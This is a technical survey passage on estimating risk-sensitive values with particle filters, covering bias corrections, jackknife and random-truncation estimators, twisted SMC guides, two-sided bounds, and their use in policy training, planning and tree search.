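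Comparing estimates at different values of β can be just as misleading. With two particles and the same policy throughout, the estimates at β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are −0.658, −0.882, −1, −1.118 and −1.342, while the true value rises from −1.663 to −0.337. The downward trend comes entirely from the sampler, but someone who trusted these estimates would conclude that the gamble appeals more to cautious agents than to risk-seeking ones.

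The plain average return is a partial check, because a particle value below E[G] for positive β, or above it for negative β, must be biased. Both numbers are estimates, so a difference between them indicates bias only if it is large compared with their standard errors. A particle value on the correct side of E[G] can still be far from V_β, as it is for four particles at β = 1.

For positive β, the expected return, the independent-rollout value and the particle value are all lower bounds on V_β, so the largest of them is the closest. In *Filtering Variational Objectives*, Maddison and colleagues similarly report the largest of three lower bounds for models trained without a particle filter. When the estimates are noisy, picking the largest introduces an upward bias, so it is safer to choose the method on one set of runs and report its result on another.

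## Measuring and reducing the bias

The leading bias of the particle estimate is −v/(2β), where v is the relative variance of the exponential-scale estimate Ẑ_K. We can subtract most of this bias if we can estimate v, or shrink it by steering the particles to reduce v. We can also run a modified filter whose bias has the opposite sign, so that the two filters bracket V_β.

### Estimating the relative variance from one run

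The obvious way to estimate v is to repeat the run many times. In 2013 Chan and Lai found a way to estimate the error of a particle filter's averages from a single run, using the particles' ancestry. Lee and Whiteley extended the idea to Ẑ_K. Each initial particle gets a label, and every child inherits its parent's label. At the last step, let S_a be the share of the total weight that belongs to descendants of initial particle a. The estimate of v is

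v̂ = 1 − (K/(K − 1))^n × (1 − Σ_a S_a²),

where n is the horizon. The last bracket is the probability that two particles, drawn in proportion to their final weights, descend from different initial particles. The factor in front corrects for the merging of families that multinomial resampling causes even when all particles have the same prospects.

With multinomial resampling, Ẑ_K² v̂ is an unbiased estimate of the variance of Ẑ_K for every K ≥ 2, and Kv̂ converges to σ², the variance in the central limit theorem. We can check the unbiasedness in the two-step example, where option A gives rewards of +1 and then −3 and option B gives 0 twice. With two particles at β = 1, v̂ is 1 if both final particles have the same ancestor. If they have different ancestors, v̂ is −1 when their final weights are equal and 0.639 when one is a copy of A and the other of B. Averaging Ẑ_K² v̂ over all runs gives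 0.247, the variance found earlier.

The corrected estimate is (1/β)(log Ẑ_K + v̂/2). For bounded rewards and a fixed horizon, its bias is of order 1/K². With four particles in the example, the correction raises the expected estimate from −0.941 to −0.771, which removes a little under half of the bias.

Lee and Whiteley tested v̂ on a model with 100 observations and a known σ² of 295, for which the leading bias of the log-likelihood with 1,000 particles is −0.15. They also suggest choosing K by doubling the number of particles until v̂ lies between 0 and a chosen threshold, then doing a fresh run with that number. In all three of their test models, averaging Ẑ_K² v̂ over several runs estimated the variance of Ẑ_K more accurately than the spread of the Ẑ_K values did.

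The method fails on long horizons because all the particles eventually share one ancestor. From then on, v̂ is 1 whatever the true relative variance. Since v̂ never exceeds 1, the correction is at most 1/(2|β|). *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (Olsson and Douc, 2017) avoids this problem by tracing only the last few generations, which introduces a bias that shrinks geometrically with the number of generations traced. But its estimator is for averages over the current particles, to which distant generations contribute little. Every generation contributes to the variance of Ẑ_K, so the approach does not directly apply here.

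A more dangerous failure occurs when the particles miss something important. In most runs of the earlier 20-step example, only copies of option A survive. They all look alike, so v̂ is close to zero and the correction barely changes the estimate.

### The jackknife

The jackknife removes the leading bias without estimating v. If an estimate from K samples has bias c/K plus smaller terms, then K times that estimate minus K − 1 times the estimate from K − 1 samples has no c term left. For K independent rollouts, let L be the logarithm of the average weight and L_{−i} the same logarithm without rollout i. The first-order jackknife estimate is

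(1/β) [K L − ((K − 1)/K) Σ_i L_{−i}].

Nowozin, in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, introduced this correction for the logarithm of an average of importance weights. Its remaining bias is of order 1/K², and *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) explains that applying the procedure J times leaves a bias of order 1/K^(J+1). The second-order version is

(1/(2β)) [K² L − 2(K − 1)² L′ + (K − 2)² L″],

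where L′ and L″ are the averages of the logarithm over all ways of leaving out one and two rollouts.

With ten independent rollouts in the two-step example at β = 1, the first-order jackknife changes the expected estimate from −0.598 to −0.562, against a target of −0.566. The remaining bias is positive, so the expected estimate is no longer a lower bound on V_β, a drawback that *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) also mentions. Higher-order jackknives amplify noise because they multiply the logarithms by large coefficients, which are 50, −81 and 32 for the second-order formula at K = 10. *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) reduces the variance by applying the jackknife to small subsets of a larger sample. The bias then depends on the subset size, and the additional samples only reduce noise.

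We can apply the jackknife by treating the Ẑ_K values from R separate runs as the weights. We cannot apply it by deleting single particles, because the remaining particles' parents were drawn using the deleted particle's weight. For two runs of two particles in the example, the logarithm of the average has mean −0.851 and standard deviation 0.85. The jackknife estimate has mean −0.583 and standard deviation 0.98, so it removes 94% of the bias but moderately increases the noise. We can also run the filter with K and with 2K particles, double the second estimate and subtract the first. With two and four particles, this gives −0.764 on average.

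### Unbiased estimates by random truncation

Using a random number of simulations can give an unbiased estimate of V_β, which is impossible in general with a fixed number. *Unbiased Monte Carlo* (2014) traces the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who used it to invert matrices. We write the target as an infinite series, stop at a random term, and divide each term by the probability of reaching it.

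Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*, apply this to the Taylor series of the logarithm. Let m = E[exp(βG)] and choose a constant c > m/2. Then

log m = log c − Σ_{k≥1} (1/k)(1 − m/c)^k.

If Ẑ^1, Ẑ^2, ... come from independent runs of the filter, the product of the first k factors (1 − Ẑ^i/c) has mean (1 − m/c)^k. Drawing a stopping point N independently of the runs gives the simplest estimate of this kind,

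(1/β) [log c − Σ_{k=1}^{N} (1/(k P(N ≥ k))) (1 − Ẑ^1/c) × ... × (1 − Ẑ^k/c)].

Suppose P(N ≥ k) = r^(k−1), so the average number of runs is 1/(1 − r). The estimate is unbiased with finite variance if the mean square of 1 − Ẑ/c is less than r. The smallest possible mean square is v/(1 + v), at c = (1 + v)m, so the method needs more than 1 + v runs on average. For two particles in the two-step example, c = 1 is close to the best value. With this c and r = 2/3, the method uses three runs on average, and the estimate has mean −0.566 and standard deviation 0.76. With c = 0.3, the mean square is 3.5, and the variance is infinite for every r.

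The best c depends on m and v, which are unknown, so Chopin, Crucinio and Singh propose an automatic way to set the tuning parameters. *SUMO* (2020) needs no c. It starts from the logarithm of a single weight and adds the change in the logarithm of the average as each further sample is included, again dividing each change by the probability of reaching it. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) warns that the variance can be high if long runs are too rare, because the few late terms are then multiplied by very large factors.

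### The ideal guide

Unlike the corrections above, a guide changes where the particles go. It makes moves with good prospects more likely and adjusts the weights to compensate.

As before, h_t(s, a) is the expectation of exp(β × the total reward after time t). The guide is ψ_t(s, a) = exp(βr(s, a)) h_t(s, a), which equals exp(β × the risk-sensitive value of all rewards from time t onwards). The guided process multiplies the ordinary probability of each next state and action by ψ_{t+1} and divides by h_t, so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the first action, it multiplies by ψ_0 and divides by m.

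**Theorem.** With this guide, every run returns V_β exactly, for any number of particles.

*Proof.* The weight of a trajectory is exp(βG) times the ratio of its ordinary to its guided probability, which is m h_0 h_1 ... h_{T−1}/(ψ_0 ψ_1 ... ψ_T). Since ψ_t = exp(βR_t) h_t and h_T = 1, everything cancels except m. ∎

The resampling weights must include the guide too. Each particle's weight at time t is its reward factor times the expected future factor h_t, divided by the guide ψ_t. This weight is always 1. The constant m enters once, at the start. Heng, Bishop and colleagues (2020) prove the result for general particle filters in *Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo*.

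In the two-step example, the ideal guide picks A with probability 0.119 and B with probability 0.881. The corrected weights are e⁻² × 0.5/0.119 for A and 0.5/0.881 for B, both of which are 0.568.

If we change only the resampling and not the choice of actions, A's weight after the first step is e⁻² instead of e. The estimate then has the same distribution as for independent rollouts, so the two-particle value improves from −1.118 to −0.783. This partial version matters when the environment is random and the simulator cannot change its transition probabilities. We can then guide the actions and the resampling, but the random transitions still leave some variance.

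To estimate the long-run value per step, we can use the same guide at every step, based on the eigenvector h from the earlier eigenvalue formula. Whiteley and Kantas approximate this guide with particles. In the example with two states, which have rewards 0 and 1, the original process switches states with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the guided process leaves the worse state with probability 0.63 and the better one with probability 0.007.

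### Learning the guide by iteration

If we knew the ideal guide we would already know V_β, so in practice we have to approximate the guide. Any positive guide leaves the mean of Ẑ_K correct, and a better one gives a smaller v. Even looking one step ahead can help a lot. In Lee and Whiteley's model with 100 observations, taking the next observation into account when moving and resampling reduces the filter's σ² from 295 to 41.

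Filters with a guide that anticipates later rewards go by the name of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Heng and colleagues learn the guide in repeated passes, which they call controlled sequential Monte Carlo:

1. Run the filter with the current guide, which is constant at first.
2. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, use least squares to fit a simple function to the logarithm of the current weight times the expected next guide, at the points that the particles visited.
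3. Multiply the old guide by the exponential of the fitted function, and repeat.

With an ideal guide, the weights would be constant and there would be nothing left to fit, so each pass fits the errors of the previous one. A pass takes as much computation as one filter run plus one regression per step, and Heng and colleagues found that a few passes were enough in their examples. The final run preserves exactness because earlier runs have already determined its guide.

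One test compared two filters for estimating the log-likelihood of Lorenz-96, a chaotic system often used to test weather forecasting methods, with 64 variables and 100 time steps. One filter looked ahead to the next observation, and the other was a controlled filter after one pass, with the same computing time. Over 100 repetitions at the highest noise level, the variance of the log-likelihood estimate divided by its squared mean was 10^(−3.1) for the look-ahead filter, with 11,468 particles, and 10^(−9.7) for the controlled filter, with 4,096, a reduction by a factor of about four million. The model suits the controlled filter unusually well, because its noise is normal and the logarithm of the guide was quadratic, which made the guided moves easy to simulate.

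A bad guide can still produce the maximum effective sample size. Suppose that in the two-step example the guide picks B with probability 0.01. If we sample ten guided trajectories, all ten follow A in 90% of runs. In those runs the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum, but the estimate is −2.68 instead of −0.566.

### Bounding the value from the other side

A bound on the opposite side can reveal such a failure. It uses the second procedure from the earlier proof of exactness, which always keeps one trajectory drawn from the distribution reweighted by exp(βG). Resampling may also copy this trajectory to other particles.

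Each run is Ẑ_K/m times as likely under the second procedure as under the ordinary filter. Multiplying 1/Ẑ_K by this ratio gives 1/m in every run, so under the second procedure

E[1/Ẑ_K] = 1/m.

By Jensen's inequality, the expectation of log Ẑ_K is now at least log m. For positive β, the ordinary filter therefore gives a lower bound on V_β and the second procedure gives an upper bound. For negative β, the two bounds swap.

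| Two-step example, β = 1 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 particles | −1.118 | −0.158 | −0.638 |
| 10 independent rollouts | −0.598 | −0.536 | −0.567 |
| 10 rollouts with the bad guide | −2.27 | 1.21 | −0.53 |

The wide gap in the last row shows that the guide is bad. When v is small, the two biases are about −v/(2β) and +v/(2β), so they nearly cancel at the midpoint. The midpoint in the last row is close to the target of −0.566 only by luck. The bounds hold in expectation, so estimating each one requires averaging over enough runs.

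An exact draw from the reweighted distribution is hard to obtain. If β is positive and no return exceeds G_max, we can get one by simulating ordinary trajectories and accepting each with probability exp(β(G − G_max)). This takes exp(β(G_max − V_β)) attempts on average. The average is 1.8 in the two-step example, but about 4 × 10²⁴ for 100 coin flips that each give a reward of 0 or −2.

### Bounds for language models

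*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced this two-sided bound for particle filters and applied it to language models. The actions are tokens, the pieces of text that the model generates one at a time. The next state is the current text with the new token added, so the transitions are deterministic and guiding the tokens is enough. If a finished text has reward r and weight exp(βr), the logarithm of the normalising constant is βV_β, and the ideal guide is again exp(β × future value).

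In one experiment, a small model trained on children's stories had to produce stories that a classifier rated at least 99% likely to be toxic. The normalising constant was the probability of such a story. Getting an exact draw meant generating ordinary stories until one qualified, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Independent samples from the original model usually contained no qualifying story, so their lower bound was useless. Resampling with a learned guide eventually brought the two bounds close together. When the guide also chose the tokens, the bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling no longer made a difference.

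Exact draws take very little computation when the task is filling in missing text. Zhao and colleagues generated 25 tokens, treated the last 10 as given, and took the first 15 as an exact draw from the distribution of texts that lead to that ending. This works only for endings that the model itself has generated.

Later work often uses the lower bound alone, which needs no exact draw. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses it to rank sampling methods. The true constant is the same for all of them, so a higher average means a smaller bias.

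*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) gives a guarantee for a single run. It estimates the Rényi entropy of a model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. For order α > 1, this entropy is −V_β at β = α − 1, with the log-probability of the answer as the return. Since Ẑ_K is positive and has mean m, it exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

V_β ≥ (1/β) log Ẑ_K − (1/β) log(1/δ)

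for positive β and any number of particles. At β = 1 and 95% confidence the margin is 3.0, which is useful only if returns vary on a larger scale than that.

Other recent work reduces the computation guides require or extends them to new models. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that choosing tokens with a separate guide takes two network evaluations per token, one for the model and one for the guide. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) instead adds a small output layer to the original network, which takes less than 5% of that network's running time. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) learns the guide iteratively for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise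 in steps.

Two papers from 2026 give results for imperfect guides. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) proves that Ẑ_K is within 50% of m with probability 1 − δ if K is at least of order n log(n/δ), times a constant that depends on how well the guide matches the true future value. An error of that size changes the particle estimate by at most 0.69/|β|. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) bounds another bias, the difference between the filter's output distribution and the reweighted distribution. This bound shrinks like 1/K and is zero when the weights are constant, as they are under the ideal guide.

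The table compares the methods. The orders of bias assume bounded rewards and a fixed horizon.

| Method | What it needs | Bias left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by v̂ | Ancestor labels and multinomial resampling | Order 1/K² | Almost none, but it fails once families merge |
| Jackknife over R runs | At least two independent runs | Order 1/R² at fixed K | More variance, and the result is no longer a bound |
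| Random truncation | A random number of runs and a rough idea of m | None | More than 1 + v runs on average, and possibly a very high variance |
| Learned guide | Control over the particles' moves | About −v/(2β), with a smaller v | Training runs and evaluations of the guide |
| Exact trajectory in the filter | A draw from the reweighted distribution | About +v/(2β) | Often a huge number of attempts to get the draw |
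| Single-run probability bound | One ordinary run | Not removed | A margin of log(1/δ)/β |

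## Policy training and planning with particle estimates

An agent that learns or plans has to compare policies. It might train on the particle value V_β,K because we want the policy that does best with K interacting particles, or as a stand-in for V_β, which is harder to optimise. One run of the filter gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of V_β,K but a biased estimate of the gradient of V_β.

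The two aims can lead to different policies even in a one-step problem. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.8 and another gives 2 or −2 with equal probability. At β = 1 the gamble has a risk-sensitive value of 1.325, so the policy with the highest V_1 always gambles. With two particles, always gambling has a particle value of 0.663 and never gambling has one of 0.8. The best policy for two particles gambles about 25% of the time and has a particle value of 0.817. Randomising helps because the estimate at positive β depends mostly on the better of the two particles, and randomising lets them take different actions.

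### The gradient of the particle value

The probability of a whole run is a product of policy probabilities, transition probabilities and resampling probabilities. Only the policy probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, because the resampling weights exp(βR_t) depend only on states and actions. The standard policy gradient argument therefore applies to the group of particles as if it were one agent. As Maddison and colleagues show,

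∇V_β,K = E[ Σ_t Σ_i ∇log π(A_t^i|S_t^i) × Σ_{u≥t} (1/β) log Z_u ].

Each action gets credit for the shared reward (1/β) log Z_u at its own step and every later one. Earlier rewards drop out because, given the past, ∇log π has mean zero. The formula is exact for any K, but its estimates are noisy because a useless action also gets credit when another particle raises the shared reward.

The gradient of V_β is a ratio of two expectations,

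∇V_β = (1/β) E[exp(βG) Σ_t ∇log π(A_t|S_t)] / E[exp(βG)],

and a single trajectory gives no simple unbiased estimate of a ratio. (The version that Maddison and colleagues print leaves out the rewards collected before each action.) The numerator alone has an unbiased estimate, but they warn that its error is large over long horizons.

In the two-step example, option A gives rewards of +1 and then −3, option B gives 0 at both steps, and the policy picks A with probability p. At p = ½ and β = 1, the derivative with respect to p is −1.523 for V_1 and −2 for the two-particle value, so gradient ascent on either value shifts the policy towards B.

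For large K, the particle value is about V_β − v/(2β), where v is the relative variance of Ẑ_K. Training on the particle value therefore also favours policies with a smaller v when β is positive and a larger v when β is negative. Favouring a larger v works against the purpose of a risk-averse objective.

### The Cliffworld experiment

A risk-seeking objective can help even an agent that cares only about the expected return. Maddison and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state problem in which the policy has a single parameter, the probability p of staying put. The expected return is 1.5p² − 2p + 1, which has local maxima of 1 at p = 0 and 0.5 at p = 1. Gradient ascent from any p above 2/3 ends at the worse maximum. As β grows, the range of starting points that lead to p = 0 expands to the whole interval.

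Their main experiment used Cliffworld, a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in one corner and has 24 steps to reach a goal at the other end of the same edge. A cliff fills the squares between them. The reward is −100 for falling off the cliff and 100 for reaching the goal, and the agent stops moving after either. Every other step has a reward of −1. The best route runs alongside the cliff and has a return of 88, but an agent following a random policy usually falls.

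With three particles at β = 1, one particle's fall lowers the group's reward for that step from −1 to −1.41. Resampling then almost certainly replaces the fallen particle with a copy of a survivor. If one particle reaches the goal, the group's reward is 98.9 and all three particles continue from there. At β = −1, by contrast, one fall makes the group's reward −98.9, and resampling copies the fallen particle.

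Maddison and colleagues trained policies with a separate table of action preferences for every time step. They tried β = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, every K from 1 to 8, and four learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.001. Policies trained at higher β explored more widely and eventually solved the task. For β = 0 they used ordinary policy gradient, which never solved it, even with 64 agents.

They also compared the filter with independent rollouts, which they called VIMCO, at β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, with eight runs of each. They counted a run as successful if its average return became positive. With three particles, only the filter succeeded in some runs. But independent rollouts solved the task under most of the conditions where the filter could, and were more reliable than the filter once they had enough trajectories to succeed.

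Eight runs are too few to settle which method is better. Zero successes in eight runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 31%. The difference between the methods would be significant at the 5% level only if the filter had succeeded in at least five of its eight runs, and Maddison and colleagues describe its successes as occasional.

The task also does not test the particle value as a stand-in for V_β. Cliffworld is deterministic, so the best route returns 88 every time and has the highest possible V_β at every β. The experiment therefore shows that positive β can help an agent find a good policy, but not that the agent learns the right attitude to risk. The comparison with β = 0 is partly confounded, because those runs used a different method of reducing gradient noise.

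### Dropping the resampling terms

The policy gradient above has no terms for resampling because the weights do not depend on the policy's parameters. They would depend on them if another policy μ generated the actions, because the weights would then include the ratio π/μ. The weights also depend on the trained parameters in *Filtering Variational Objectives*, where Maddison and colleagues train a statistical model and its proposal together. In both cases, changing the parameters changes both the average weights and the choice of parents in resampling.

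Writing each random draw as a function of the parameters and independent noise makes the average weights smoothly differentiable. The choice of a parent is discrete, so it needs a score term like the one in the policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the choice by the logarithm of all the later factors. These terms often increased the variance of the gradient by six orders of magnitude.

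Maddison and colleagues therefore dropped them. In tests on speech and four music datasets, models trained without the terms did much better on both training and held-out data. Many runs with the terms never improved on their random starting point, even with a baseline to reduce the noise. Maddison and colleagues stress that this is an empirical result and that a biased gradient can in principle make training diverge.

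The two-step example shows how the shortcut can fail. Suppose the filter always draws A and B with equal probability and uses the weights to correct for the policy's p. The table gives the expected derivative with respect to p at p = ½ and β = 1, with two particles.

| Gradient | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient of V_1 | −1.523 |
| Particle value with fixed draws, all terms | −1.028 |
| Same, without the resampling terms | +0.462 |

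Without the resampling terms, the gradient has the wrong sign, so training would move towards A. It includes the increase in Z_0 from giving A more weight, but not the later loss from copying A more often.

### Score climbing

Another approach estimates the gradient of V_β directly. The ratio formula gives ∇V_β as 1/β times the average of Σ_t ∇log π(A_t|S_t) over trajectories reweighted by exp(βG), which is Fisher's identity. In the example, the reweighted probability of A is 0.119 and the score is 2 for A and −2 for B, which gives −1.523.

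Drawing from the reweighted distribution is the difficult step. An ordinary particle filter can choose a final particle with probability proportional to its weight and trace its ancestry, but with few particles this approximates the distribution poorly. With two particles in the example, the filter chooses A with probability 0.527, so the expected gradient is +0.106.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing*, use a conditional particle filter instead. Each iteration has three steps:

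1. Run the filter with one particle forced to follow a reference trajectory, which always survives resampling.
2. Choose a new reference trajectory by working backwards through the particles, taking into account their weights and how likely each was to lead to the next state.
3. Move the policy's parameters along Σ_t ∇log π for the new trajectory.

The first step resembles the second procedure in the earlier proof of exactness, except that the reference comes from the previous iteration rather than from an exact draw. If the policy stays fixed, the references form a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is exactly the reweighted one, even with two particles. In the example, the reference switches from A to B with probability 0.128 per iteration and from B to A with probability 0.0173. The long-run share of A is therefore 0.0173/(0.0173 + 0.128) = 0.119, the correct value.

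The gradient is still biased early on, because the chain still depends on its starting trajectory. In the example, this bias shrinks by about 15% per iteration. If the step sizes decrease suitably and some regularity conditions hold, Gu and Kong's 1998 theorem guarantees convergence as the number of updates grows, for any number of particles. To reduce noise, Abdulsamad and colleagues average the gradient over several trajectories drawn backwards from the same run.

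They tested the method on swinging up a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a double pendulum, with 100 time steps and limited force. Each system had ten random seeds and 256 or 512 particles. The conditional filter consistently did better than the ordinary one, and both were competitive with two standard policy gradient methods, TRPO and PPO. However, the method needs the transition probabilities as well as a simulator, and the comparison equalised the number of interactions only in the policy-update stage. The tests measured expected cost, so they do not show how close the learned policies come to the best V_β. (The objective is risk-seeking, since a positive parameter on negative costs corresponds to positive β.)

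Methods without particles have their own biases. Jonnalagadda and colleagues learn a transition model and use it in a lower bound, which avoids averaging exponentials inside the logarithm. When the learned model matches the true transitions, the bound replaces the logarithm of the expected exponential with a plain expectation. The training procedure also subtracts a term for the entropy of the transitions. More data does not remove either error, but both disappear when transitions are deterministic.

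### Trust-region twisted planners

A planner simulates possible futures from the current state before each decision. Particle planners run K particles a few steps ahead, add a learned value for everything after that, and use the results to improve the probabilities of the first action.

de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*, estimate what they call the soft value of each first action, which is the risk-sensitive value at β = 1 of the rewards that follow under the current policy. The improved policy multiplies the current probability of each action by the exponential of its soft value.

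They state that this policy never has a lower expected return than the current one. Their argument assumes that the policy maximises expected return minus a penalty for departing from the current policy. This holds when transitions are deterministic but can fail when they are random, as Maddison and colleagues point out. Suppose the current policy chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns 0 and one that returns −3 or 2 with equal probability. The soft value of the second action is 1.31, so the new policy takes it 79% of the time, and the expected return falls from −0.25 to −0.39.

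After resampling, all the particles often descend from one first action, and a policy based on counting survivors then gives that action probability 1. De Vries and colleagues instead keep a running total for every first action. At each step they add the logarithm of the average new weight among the action's surviving descendants. If an action has no descendants left, its total stays the same. Taking the logarithm of an average biases these totals, probably most for actions with few descendants. Any error in the learned value also remains, however many particles are used.

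The other main change is a guide that favours actions with high learned values but limits how far the sampling policy can move from the current one. The guide helped most in tests with few particles. Using four particles and planning four steps ahead, the planner learned faster than an earlier particle planner on all four main tasks, over 30 seeds each. On Ant, a simulated walking robot, using the planner's own values as training targets raised the final return from 6,912 to 7,457. Moving particles out of finished episodes made little difference on the game Snake, where the scores were 44.7 without it and 45.7 with it.

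A planner can also use particles without an exponential objective. In *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2025) weight each particle by the ratio of an improved policy's action probabilities to the current policy's, so the target is the expected return of the improved policy. They prove that the policy the filter approximates improves on the current one if the model and the action values are exact. To keep several first actions under consideration, their algorithm repeatedly halves the number of candidates and doubles the particles for each. It outperformed the trust-region planner and, unlike a basic particle planner, continued to improve with deeper search.

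### Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search

Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind AlphaZero, stores an average value for every state it has explored and adds new states one path at a time. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) adds up to N states at once by following N random paths in parallel. It draws the paths from a more random version of the search policy, corrects for this with weights, and merges duplicate paths. The method does not use resampling.

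This method also estimates expected return, not V_β. A simple version, which samples directly from the search policy, gives an unbiased estimate of that policy's value. The full version is biased at finite N but consistent, with an error of order 1/√N. A final reweighting step changes which policy's value the method estimates, and the error relative to this new target is also of order 1/√N. These results assume an exact deterministic model and evaluations of new states that are correct on average. A neural network's evaluations may not be correct on average, and adding particles does not remove a bias that the evaluations share.

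The experiments covered ten environments, including chess, Go, robot control and a language model playing the puzzle game Sokoban. The method matched or beat two common ways of running tree search in parallel. Over three seeds, a Go player learned more from each training position when trained with four particles than with a standard serial search, but the four-particle search also evaluated four times as many paths. The advantage disappeared with a quarter as many training positions per step.

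### Self-normalised averages

The bias in the full version comes from a ratio, not from a logarithm. To estimate the average of a function f under a reweighted distribution, the usual formula is

Σ_i w_i f_i / Σ_i w_i,

which is a self-normalised average. Its numerator and denominator are each unbiased up to a constant, but their ratio is not. For K independent samples, with weights scaled to have mean 1 and F as the true average, the leading bias is −E[w²(f − F)]/K, compared with −Var(w)/(2βK) for the logarithm.

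Both biases shrink like 1/K. The sign of the logarithm's bias depends only on the sign of β, whereas replacing f with −f reverses the ratio's bias. If f is constant, the ratio has no bias, even when the weights vary. With ten independent rollouts in the two-step example at β = 1, the self-normalised estimate of A's reweighted probability averages 0.139 instead of 0.119.

Oren and colleagues could avoid the ratio. They know both policies' probabilities, so the mean of their weights is exactly 1 and they could divide by N instead of the sum of the weights. The resulting estimate would be unbiased at the root, but states further down the tree would need separate weights that restart at each depth. They use the ratio because it is numerically stable and can have lower variance. With weights exp(βG), dividing by the mean is not possible because the mean, E[exp(βG)], is itself the unknown quantity.

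When a fixed policy generates independent rollouts and the weights correct for its difference from the policy being trained, differentiating the logarithm of the average weight gives a self-normalised average of the trajectory scores. The bias of this gradient estimate is therefore the gradient of the logarithm's bias. With two rollouts in the example, the estimate's expectation is −0.762, half the correct value of −1.523.

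### Tree search for the risk-sensitive value

Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, estimate a risk-sensitive value, the lowest achievable (1/β) log E[exp(β × total cost)]. Their β is positive for a risk-averse agent because it multiplies costs. In terms of rewards, they maximise V_{−β}. With discounting, they multiply β by the discount factor at each step down the tree, as the static criterion requires.

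The algorithm replaces the average cost at each decision with the logarithm of an average exponential. It then subtracts a bonus from each action's estimate, larger for actions tried less often, and picks the action with the lowest result. The analysis starts with a single repeated choice whose cost distributions can drift, then applies the result to the tree level by level.

For the single choice, with costs between −R and R, the expected estimate after n trials differs from the optimum by at most a constant times exp(2βR)/√n. This bound shrinks more slowly than the 1/K bias for a fixed policy because the estimate includes trials of worse actions. The exponential factor can also make the bound very weak. For R = 10 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 22,000, so even if the constant is 1, the bound falls below 1 only after roughly 500 million trials.

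There are also two ways to combine the actions' estimates, and they give the same result in risk-neutral search but not here. The first averages the estimates, weighting each by its action's number of trials. The second averages the exponentials of all the observed costs and then takes the logarithm. Santos and colleagues prove that both converge to the optimal value. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never higher than the second, so at finite n it gives the more optimistic estimate of the cost.
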